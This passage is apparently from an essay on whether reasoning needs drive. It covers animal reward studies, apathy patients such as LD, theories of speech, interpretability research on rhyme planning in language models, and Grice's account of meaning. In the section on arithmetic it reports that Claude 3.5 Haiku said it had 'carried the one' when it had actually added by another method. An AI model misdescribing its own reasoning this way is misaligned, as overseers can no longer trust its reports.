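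They also prove that an animal that maximises reward, defined as a fall in drive, keeps its body as close to balance as it can if it values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. An animal that eats both meals immediately, one after the other, collects 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. If it waits one step before starting, it collects 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 4 = 14.04. Without the reduction for delay, both animals would collect 16, and so would one that nearly starved before eating. The proof follows quickly from the definition of reward. It shows that the definition is coherent, but experiments have to show whether animals' brains use anything like it.

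Some experiments fit Keramati and Gutkin's model well. It explains why animals act before they have any deficit, which Hull's theory could not explain well. In one study, experimenters gave rats a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to produce heat in advance. In the model, producing heat early is the best policy because it avoids a larger departure from the set point later.

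In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight into the stomach, although both routes relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will help. The estimate would be zero for water that bypasses the mouth and too high for saccharin. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to the appetite for salt.

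Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a system of bodily regulation, which leaves out novelty and company. Curiosity therefore remains unexplained more than 70 years after Butler's monkeys worked for a look through a window. Much of what people think about in a day is closer to curiosity than to hunger.

### How rats connect actions with what they want

In Hull's theory, a habit links a situation to a response and contains no information about the food that follows. A rat with only such habits would not know what it was pressing a lever for. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981 with the method now called outcome devaluation, which underlies Dickinson's distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

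Adams and Dickinson gave rats two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other whatever they did. After each rat had eaten one of the two kinds, Adams and Dickinson injected it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Some rats came to avoid the pellets they had earned, and others the free ones. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but this no longer delivered anything.

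The rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed the lever less than those that had learned to dislike the free ones. Illness can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have discovered during the test that the lever produced something nasty, because it produced nothing. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are no longer worth having.

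Training can also make behaviour persist after its outcome loses value. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats trained with 500 did not. Later researchers have not always reproduced this effect. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce it in people.

Hunger also influences goals indirectly. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat their fill before testing them. They kept pressing at much the same rate unless they had previously eaten that food when they weren't hungry. The rats apparently had to learn what the food was worth to them in each state. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which the body's current state directly determines the value of every expected outcome. It suggests that a drive shapes thought partly by affecting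 what an animal learns to want, and that this learning can persist after the drive has gone.

### Bodily feelings and the gambling task

Many human choices, such as those between jobs or investments, are far removed from bodily needs. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the body helps with these choices too. He described a patient, Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He also felt very little, even about his own misfortunes.

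Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that when someone considers an option that turned out badly before, the brain reproduces part of the bodily state that accompanied the outcome, such as a tightening stomach. The feeling marks the option as dangerous, so the person can drop it without working through all its consequences. The brain may also simulate the bodily state without involving the body, which Damasio called an "as-if" loop. Without such markers, every option looks equally worth examining. Another of Damasio's patients spent almost half an hour listing the advantages of two possible dates for an appointment. When Damasio suggested one of them, the patient accepted it at once.

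The main experimental evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks work.

| Decks | Win on each card | Total losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Most healthy players begin by sampling all the decks and gradually move to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to A and B. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues also measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more when they were about to draw from a bad deck, even before they could say it was bad. The patients showed no such response. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks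 were bad but still chose from them, so their reasoning seemed to have stopped influencing their actions.

Critics have found simpler explanations for much of this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail in 2004 and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so an unconscious bodily signal may not have been guiding them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that decks A and B begin with several wins, so players must first learn to like them and then change their minds. When the researchers rearranged the cards so that the heavy losses appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have struggled with the original task because they had trouble unlearning a preference.

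The sweating may reflect how much is at stake rather than whether the choice is wise. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the amounts so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that largely abolishes such bodily reactions, also perform normally on the task. Damasio can answer that their brains use the as-if loop, but a hypothesis that allows for either a bodily response or a simulated one is hard to test. Elliot's inability to run his life is better evidence than the gambling task that the intelligence measured by tests is not enough for good decisions, but his case doesn't establish whether missing bodily signals were the cause.

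### Loss of psychic self-activation

Elliot had trouble choosing among things to do, while other patients do not start anything on their own. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first of them in 1981, a man whose brain had been damaged by a reaction to a wasp sting. He did nothing when left alone, but he could play bridge at a high level when other people prompted him. Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) reported three such patients, all with normal intellectual capacities, in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that connect with the frontal lobes and help start and select actions.

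Neurologists have several names for this syndrome, including loss of psychic self-activation and athymhormia. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) defines it by a lack of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically report that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

The syndrome can extend to basic needs. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. A young woman whose parents had left her under a beach umbrella stayed in place as the shade moved away, and they found her badly sunburnt. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, such patients feel hunger and pain but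 lack the will to react. In some of them, the bodily signal seems to survive without the urge to act on it, though the police officer may have lost the signal itself.

In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues asked patients with this syndrome to squeeze a hand grip, either as hard as instructed or as hard as they liked to win different sums of money. The patients could adjust their force to the instructions, but they did not squeeze harder for larger sums. Their skin still responded to the money, as it does in people excited by a reward. They could evaluate the reward, but the evaluation no longer affected what they did. This complicates the somatic marker hypothesis, because their bodily response to the reward did not influence their effort.

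### Patient LD

In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) followed one patient, LD, for three years and tested both his drive and his reasoning. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide with eight years of schooling. A heroin overdose stopped his circulation for an unknown time, and he spent 15 days in a coma. After he woke, he did not speak or start any activity unless prompted. He acknowledged that he was ill and had trouble with his voice, language and memory, but he never complained. When the doctors asked him directly, he said his mind was completely empty.

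He also said he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. The doctors never observed any, even when they tried to provoke them. His voice was faint, but he could raise it for a while when asked. He had a mild compulsion to count and check things, which is common in this syndrome. Neither levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, nor an antidepressant made a noticeable difference.

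At four months, LD could not finish the tests because he lacked initiative. At 15 months he completed them, including Raven's matrices, in which each problem shows a pattern with a missing piece and the test-taker picks the piece that fits. He scored 99 on the matrices, where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

| Test | Expected score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
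|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Producing words that begin with a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Recalling a list of words without cues | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Recalling the same list, with cues where needed | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Sorting cards by rules he had to think of | 15 ± 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Sorting cards with explicit cues | 23 ± 1 | 24 | 24 |

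By 36 months LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He reported more thoughts and stronger emotions, and he had begun to dream again. His scores for loss of drive and for emotional indifference had each improved by about 75 per cent since the 15-month assessment. Most of his cognitive deficits remained, and he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

The Raven's score matters most here because LD achieved it while his drive was still severely reduced. He later scored 92, after most of his drive had returned. The seven-point fall is too small to mean much, but the recovery clearly did not bring the jump in reasoning that one would expect if the lack of drive had been suppressing it.

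LD recalled few words unaided but many more when the examiner offered a category as a hint, and he sorted cards well once someone told him what to look for. The hints probably didn't improve his recall by supplying the drive he lacked, because his unaided recall fell slightly, from 15 to 13, while his drive was recovering. His poor recall more likely came from damage to executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and search their memories. The number of words he produced did rise, from three to nine, so lack of drive may have contributed to his difficulty producing words.

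LD is far from an ideal test case. The lack of oxygen had injured his brain widely, reducing blood flow to the frontal lobes on both sides and shrinking both hippocampi, which are important for memory. His executive functions were clearly impaired, and his verbal score of 79 was well below average. Nobody had tested him before the overdose, so no one can tell how much of that score reflects the injury and how much his short schooling. He kept one kind of reasoning, on problems that somebody put in front of him, which is too little to say that he lost his drive and kept his intelligence.

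### Cleaner cases

Riveros and colleagues cite patients with smaller injuries, which make the separation between drive and cognition more convincing. All had damage to the globus pallidus, one of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. In 1996, Mori and colleagues described a patient with damage to the lower part who lost motivation but showed no impairment of executive functions. Haaxma and colleagues had described the opposite pattern in 1993, in a patient with damage to the upper part who had impaired executive functions but still started things unprompted.

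The two patients show that motivation and thinking can each fail without the other, so they probably depend on partly separate circuits. Either patient alone would be weaker evidence. If only motivation ever failed by itself, for example, it might be more fragile than thinking, and any injury would affect it first. In LD, the worst damage was in the upper parts of the basal ganglia, while much of the lower part had survived. Riveros and colleagues think this is why his drive recovered and his executive functions did not.

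A third patient they cite, whom Miller and colleagues described in 2006, had intact cognition after damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus. He is a less useful example of lost drive because he felt hopeless and guilty and lacked energy, which suggests depression. Patients with loss of psychic self-activation usually report no sadness.

Habib retells the case of a travelling salesman who recovered in the reverse order to LD. Two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the cortex, left him with poor memory, poor abstract reasoning and no initiative. Over the next 12 months his cognitive problems gradually disappeared, but his drive did not return. Every morning he stayed in bed until somebody encouraged him to get up, and once dressed he went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day.

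Habib's own patient, a 60-year-old university professor, kept an intact memory and a high level of intellectual functioning after small strokes in the basal ganglia. Before the strokes, he had been so energetic that he started work at three in the morning. Over the next seven years, he still did some of his teaching out of routine and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. He would sit motionless in front of Habib until someone asked him a question. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about, he said he had had "no idea, no question, no thought at all". He usually answered other questions briefly and sensibly.

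But the professor did very badly on one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the examiner says only whether each card has been sorted correctly and the test-taker must discover the rule. After 50 cards the professor had not found the first rule. The examiner supplies a goal, but unlike in a Raven's problem, the test-taker must keep thinking of possible rules, trying them and abandoning the ones that fail. The police officer was moderately impaired on the same test. Even in fairly pure cases, then, patients best retain the thinking that a task directly prompts.

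Such cases are rare, and damage to the basal ganglia often has other effects. In their 1994 review of published cases, *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, Bhatia and Marsden found abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus. Doctors are also more likely to write up a patient who combines striking inertia with good test results than one who is merely slow and confused. The cases show that reasoning can survive a severe loss of drive, but not how often it does.

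### How far prompting goes

Prompts from another person give these patients both a task and the motivation to continue. Scientific American reports that they pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. In their review, *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020) likewise found that a reminder may be enough to get patients started, but that they often need further cues to finish. Healthy people usually need a task explained only once because their own motivation keeps them at it, whereas these patients stop thinking when the prompting stops.

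Apathy can impair what people do even when a task prompts them frequently, not only what they do without being asked. D'Ippolito, Spinelli and colleagues (2023), in *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, gave brain-injured patients a long series of trials in which they had to press a key according to the middle item in a row, such as the S in HHSHH. Five patients with apathy failed to respond on more trials than healthy people did. Five patients without apathy were slower than healthy people but did not miss significantly more trials. The groups were very small, and only two of the apathetic patients had mainly the self-activation form.

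People can fail to start an action without lacking drive. Buckle, Poliakoff and Gowen (2023), in *The blind men and the elephant*, argue that starting an action takes executive function, motivation and movement, and that a problem with any of them can look the same from outside. Some autistic people, for instance, report being unable to begin something they badly want to do. LD had problems of all three kinds, since he also developed stiff postures in his left hand and foot and was very slow to begin walking. His report of mental emptiness and the return of his thoughts and dreams are therefore better evidence of lost drive than his stillness.

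These patients mostly support Hume's view. They can work out what would follow from an action and still not take it, as he would expect of reason without passion. The professor's case fits his view less well. The professor said that he did things just because he ought to, without any liking for them, and that he ate only "by principle." Someone who sides with Nagel can accept this account and conclude that recognising a reason was enough to make him eat. Hume could reply that the professor still had a faint wish to do the proper thing, or that he was following old habits. A similar reply applies to prompting. If LD answered questions because he still had some slight inclination to cooperate, then he was reasoning with very little motivation rather than none.

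LD's Raven's score nevertheless counts against the idea that good reasoning always needs a strong drive behind it at the time. An examiner's request can replace much of what hunger, ambition or curiosity normally contributes. It works least well as a replacement when a person must decide what to think about, make a plan or choose among options that nobody has narrowed. LD's case cannot help settle the separate question of whether only living things can care about anything, because he was himself a living thing.

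All of these patients had drives when they were growing up. LD had them for 26 years before his overdose, and the professor had them for 60. They probably learned many of their first words in order to get something or to share it with someone. Balleine's rats kept pressing for food after their hunger had gone because of what they had learned while hungry, and an adult's ability to reason may persist in a similar way. The comparison between LD and a language model without a task is limited because the model never had a drive to lose. Testing whether a human could learn to reason without ever having wanted anything would require a child who had no drives from birth, but a child who never wanted milk would be unlikely to live long enough to be tested.

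## How does speaking differ from generating text?

Patients such as LD can answer a question but hardly ever start a conversation. In *Speaking* (1989), the psychologist Willem Levelt describes talking as a series of stages in which a speaker forms an intention, turns it into a message, finds words and grammar for the message, and produces sound. These patients seldom form the intention unprompted.

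### From thirst to speech

When the hiker asks a stranger for water, she decides what she wants to achieve before she chooses any words. In Levelt's view, this decision depends partly on the speaker's needs, beliefs and obligations. Thirst gives the hiker a reason to speak, and she then forms a communicative intention. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Levelt (1993) defines this as an intention that the speaker wants the listener to recognise.

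Next she works out what to say. She could mention the heat, ask whether the stranger has a bottle to spare, or say directly that she wants water. She decides how polite to be, makes herself the topic and presents the water as the new information. The result is a message, a structure of concepts that she hasn't yet put into English.

She then finds words for the concepts, and each word has grammatical requirements. "Like" needs a subject for the person and an object for the thing, so "I" goes before it and "some water" after. Next she retrieves the sounds of the words, including the stress on the first syllable of "water", and the muscles of her mouth and throat produce them. The stages overlap, so she can be saying "I would like" while still deciding between "some water" and "something to drink".

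Speaking is mostly automatic. Speakers pick two or three words a second from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which leaves no time to weigh each choice. They save their attention for what they want to get across and for checking the result. In one of Levelt's examples, a speaker describing a pattern says "a v-, a horizontal line". The speaker stopped after the first sound of "vertical", so they had presumably noticed the mistake in inner speech, before it was audible.

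Slips of the tongue also suggest that the stages work fairly independently. *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) quotes someone who said that Seymour "sliced the knife with a salami". The sentence is grammatical, so the process that puts words in order apparently doesn't check whether they make sense.

On average, speakers pick a wrong word less than once in a thousand words, for example by saying "Don't burn your toes" when they mean "fingers". Levelt's colleague Ardi Roelofs explains such errors by supposing that a concept activates its own word strongly and the words for related concepts weakly. In his theory, the probability of selecting a word at a given instant is its activation divided by the total activation of all words. If "water" had 1,999 units and "tea" had one, the hiker would ask for tea once in 2,000 attempts. The theory also fits the finding that people name a picture of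 a sheep more slowly if they hear "goat" at the same moment than if they hear "house".

Here human speech comes close to what a language model does, since a program also draws each token from a set of competitors. But if the hiker says "tea", the word doesn't match the message she had already formed, so she has made a mistake and will probably correct it. If a program draws "tea" from a pretrained model's probabilities for the same sentence, the draw need not conflict with any message, because pretraining doesn't require a model to form one first. The model can also go on to write "or rather, water", but if it hadn't formed a message, it would have nothing to correct.

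Levelt's theory has the least detail about the first stage of speaking, choosing what to say, which is where wanting matters most. He wrote in 1995 that researchers understood this stage worst, and that treating the choice of content as a single process, separable from the rest of human intelligence, was certainly an oversimplification. Picture-naming experiments measure how quickly people find words, but the experimenter decides what they will talk about, so the results reveal little about how speakers make that choice.

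### Requests, descriptions and replies

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech without inner intentions. In his book *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he classified utterances by what controls them and gave the classes new names. Behaviorist Book Club's guide for therapists, also titled *Verbal Behavior*, lists the main ones. A mand depends on the speaker's motivation, a tact on something nonverbal, and an intraverbal on other words that it doesn't simply repeat. The hiker produces a mand if she says "water" because she is thirsty, a tact if she says it on seeing a stream, and an intraverbal if she says it because a friend has asked what ice melts into.

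By this classification, a pretrained model that adds "water" to "I would like some" produces an intraverbal, even though the sentence has the form of a request. A model that labels a photograph of a stream comes closer to producing a tact. Mands are harder to find. When a coding system asks its user which of two files to change, it does so because it lacks information, and the answer allows it to continue the work. The question functions much like a mand, but the need for information comes from the user's task and not from any deprivation of the system itself.

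The linguist Noam Chomsky thought B. F. Skinner's account of speech as behavior controlled by stimuli was empty. *Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) discusses Skinner's example of someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly under the control of subtle properties of the picture. The same person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have to name a different property for each remark, which he could identify only after hearing it, so his account can't predict what the person will say.

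The same objection applies to mands. In the laboratory, Skinner measured drive by hours of deprivation, which works for a hungry rat. But the hiker may ask for water to wash a cut, fill a radiator or start a conversation with an attractive stranger. An observer who comes up with a deprivation to fit each case is inferring it from the request.

Chomsky's argument is weaker against calling a language model's output intraverbal, because an experimenter has the complete text that precedes each token, can change one word of it, and can measure how the probabilities shift before the program selects a token. But Chomsky also insisted that predicting the behavior of a complex organism "(or machine)" would normally require knowledge of its internal structure, which applies to language models too. The label "intraverbal" identifies what the output depends on but leaves out how the model produces it.

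Some people now see the success of language models as evidence for Skinner's account of language. According to *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?*, their skill in conversation challenges the foundations of Chomsky's approach, which holds that humans are born with a specific capacity for language. The models show that a network can learn grammar from examples, though from far more words than any child hears. They support Skinner's own theory less strongly. Skinner thought that speakers learn from the consequences of what they say, whereas pretraining corrects a model's predictions of what other people wrote. He also thought that the speaker's own contribution is simple, which is hard to reconcile with a network that has billions of adjustable weights.

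### Speech that needs little intention

People don't form a fresh intention for everything they say. Levelt notes that adults have whole messages stored in memory. In a language class, the hiker might recite "I would like some water" from a phrasebook when she isn't thirsty. Reciting a sentence still involves some of the later stages. Levelt mentions a minister who said "With this wing I thee red" instead of "With this ring I thee wed". He hadn't composed the sentence, but he must have been assembling its sounds as he spoke, since he swapped two of them.

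Sleep-talking requires even less intention. Some sleepers produce grammatical sentences and pause as if for a reply, and they usually remember nothing in the morning.

Confabulation is different because the speaker still intends to answer. A man with severe memory loss who has been in hospital for a month may tell a doctor that he spent yesterday at the office. He believes what he says, but he has failed to check it against what happened. Of these three kinds of speech, confabulation is the most like a language model's confident reference to a book that doesn't exist, because both are fluent, plausible answers that haven't been checked.

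Speech can depend on a present intention to very different degrees, from a thirsty hiker's request for water to a sentence mumbled in sleep. On that scale, a language model completing a phrase is not far from a person reciting one. But the comparison covers only the moment of speaking, and a person who talks in their sleep will still wake up with wants, such as food.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

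Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose connections carry probabilities. On this view, a model's conclusion is where the walk stops, not something it settled before producing the words. When they compare the stages of human and machine judgement, they put statistical inference where humans have emotion, motivation and goals.

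Calling text generation a walk accurately describes sampling, but it doesn't explain how the model computes the probabilities at each step. That computation could include looking ahead.

Rhyming verse is a good way to find out, because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

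The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The words might have been present without having any effect, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the inserted word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the whole line changed to suit the new ending, becoming "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When the researchers inserted "green" at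 each position in turn in the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the line break.

This is strong evidence that the model sometimes plans, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the method may have missed such features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

Planning also occurs in ordinary prose. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models in the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, "accountant". The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an".

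Reading a future word from a model's internal state is weaker evidence of planning than changing that state and observing the effect on the output. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that, when a model is choosing between "a" and "an", the next word can appear among a probe's top five guesses about 90 per cent of the time. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which plans nothing. They count a model as planning only if its representation of the later word causes it both to produce that word and to write something that prepares for it.

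Later work on rhyme in openly available models gave mixed results by that standard. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. After a line about a house of "reddish brick", the model would normally have written "every trick", but when pushed towards a different rhyme it wrote "sun and rain". The method worked in all 23 models they tested, and it changed words in the middle of the second line as well as the rhyme.

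In most of those models, though, it worked well only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there may merely alter the sound that the model later rhymes with. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) supports this interpretation. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. When they replaced this activity with activity from another poem, up to 63 per cent of Gemma's lines took the other poem's rhyme. The same replacement had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large.

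Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that the larger Qwen-3 models represented a rhyme early, but that it seldom affected the words leading up to it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four much smaller models. He argues that this limits where the original result applies but does not refute it.

A model can evidently rhyme without planning the line, much as a person can reach the end of a sentence and then search for a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans the line. All the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their failures to plan are poor evidence about newer systems.

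Planning a rhyme does not establish whether a model wants one. The goal of rhyming came from the prompt, which contained a request for a couplet. The goal also came from the prompt in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), where the model had to write a sentence of a set length ending in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always hit the exact length.

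Haiku may have wanted "rabbit" even though it wrote towards "green" as soon as somebody inserted that instead. If a surgeon could replace the hiker's desire for water with a desire for gravel, the hiker would presumably ask for gravel, and that wouldn't show she had never wanted water. A better test would be whether the aim lasts beyond the line, and whether the model returns to it after an interruption. The rhyme experiments did not test either.

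### What the training objective does and doesn't explain

If a model can choose an ending and write towards it, "just a next-token predictor" is an incomplete description of it. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares people and models at several levels and argues that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

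| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the overall design | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
| What shapes the connections during learning | Largely prediction of what the senses will report next | Largely prediction of the next token |
| What happens during a calculation | Steps such as carrying the one | Whatever procedure the training produced |

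Alexander argues that knowing a model learned by predicting tokens doesn't reveal how it adds. He compares the model to a person adding 36 and 59. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and predictive coding, a theory Alexander also relies on, holds that brains learn by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. But the person isn't thinking about reproduction or sensory prediction. She adds six and nine, writes down five and carries the one. Alexander concedes that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off", because evolution corresponds to the AI companies and token prediction corresponds to the brain's sensory prediction, but he keeps it because it is easier to explain.

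Lindsey and colleagues happened to examine the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features produced a rough estimate near 92, while another computed the last digit, five, from the six and the nine. Together they gave 95. This is a method of adding rather than a guess about which words often appear together, so it supports Alexander's main point.

It also complicates his view that both people and models do arithmetic by familiar steps such as carrying the one. When a user asked the model how it had reached the answer, it replied that it had carried the one. A person who says this has usually done it, but the model had learned to add by a different method from the one it had learned to describe.

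Alexander's argument removes a bad reason for denying that models think, but it can't show that a particular model is thinking in a particular case. That takes the kind of evidence Lindsey and colleagues collected. The parallel between the two kinds of prediction is also incomplete. A pretrained model outputs its predictions. The hiker's brain may predict what she is about to see and hear, but when she speaks, she is making a request rather than reporting those predictions.

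Further training weakens that contrast. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a model that has begun a dirty joke. The model may be able to predict that the joke most likely ends in a swear word but still write a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

### What works like hunger in a deployed model?

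Arithmetic is a more favourable example for Alexander than eating would have been, because the pressures that shaped people's brains are mostly hard to see while they add. Evolution shaped the hiker's brain over millions of years, but it also left her with thirst, which rises and falls with the state of her body throughout her life. If she gets thirsty enough, she will stop adding and look for water. Alexander mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy with a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. The monk can choose against what evolution favoured, but he may have to resist sexual desire for years to keep the oath.

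Reward can't play this role in a deployed model, which receives none in ordinary use. Habits from training, such as avoiding swear words, operate in every conversation. But they don't grow stronger the longer they go unsatisfied, so they resemble temperament more than hunger. A user's instruction gives the model a direction, much as an examiner's urging did for LD, but it comes from outside and doesn't reflect any shortage in the model.

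The nearest thing to hunger in these experiments is a signal that tracks how much of a task remains. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 models that become active near the end of a line of verse and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* attributes control of sentence length to "countdown" heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Like hunger and thirst, these signals change with the situation and affect what the system does next. But a missed rhyme makes the verse worse without impairing the model, whereas a hiker who ignores her thirst for long enough will collapse.

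Engineers could build something closer to hunger. The software running a model could regularly add the remaining computing budget to the model's input, and the model could give shorter answers as the budget ran low. The system would then be responding to a need of its own, but the signal would still be more like a fuel gauge than a drive unless running low also pushed the system to get more computing power.

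## Can words mean anything if their producer intends nothing?

A language model that completes "I would like some" with "water" produces the same sentence as a thirsty hiker. Some philosophers think the sentence means the same thing in both cases. Others think the model's output only looks like English and means nothing. Much of this dispute goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained meaning in terms of what people intend.

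### What speakers mean and what sentences mean

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the word "mean". Spots on the skin that mean measles have natural meaning, so if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called this non-natural meaning. Language has this kind of meaning, since a false sentence is still meaningful.

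Grice traced non-natural meaning to intentions, but intending to make someone believe something isn't enough. A man might leave somebody else's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect its owner, but nobody would say he meant by it that the owner was guilty. In another example, Mr X sees either a photograph or a drawing of his wife with another man. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he realised that whoever drew it wanted to tell him something, since otherwise it might be a doodle.

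For Grice, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience, and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognises her intention. The hiker wants the stranger to see that she is asking for water and to give her some for that reason. If she fainted, he might also give her water, but she wouldn't have meant anything by fainting.

Grice rejected the idea that a sign's meaning is its learned tendency to go with certain beliefs. People who see a man put on a tail coat, for example, tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, and he probably put it on because he is. But putting on a tail coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance." If Grice is right, learning which words tend to go together isn't enough to give a system's words meaning.

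What a speaker means can differ from what her sentence means. "I'm parched" describes a state of the body, but a hiker may say it to ask for a drink. As a "first shot", Grice suggested that a sentence's standing meaning depends on what people in general intend to achieve with it. He didn't think that speakers consciously plan each remark. We assume they intend what their words normally convey, and in doubtful cases we look at the context. For example, if a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, we can tell that he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

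This account allows two views of a sentence that nobody intended. If standing meaning depends on people in general, the sentence might keep its meaning anyway. Grice's remark on traffic lights suggests this view. A red light means that traffic must stop, although it would be unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this when the light changed. Alternatively, marks might become a sentence only when somebody uses them as one.

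### A poem written by waves

The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took the second view in *Against Theory* (1982). They imagine someone walking along a beach who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. She can read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the poem's second stanza below the first. Now she needs an explanation, perhaps that the sea is alive or that Wordsworth's ghost is at work. Knapp and Michaels argue that if the waves made the marks by chance, the marks only resemble words and are not a poem, even an authorless one.

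They argued against the idea that a text first has a meaning and that critics can then decide whether to take the author's intention into account. They thought a text has no meaning unless somebody intended one. They also mentioned computers, but thought the beach example couldn't settle whether computers speak, because that depends on whether computers can have intentions.

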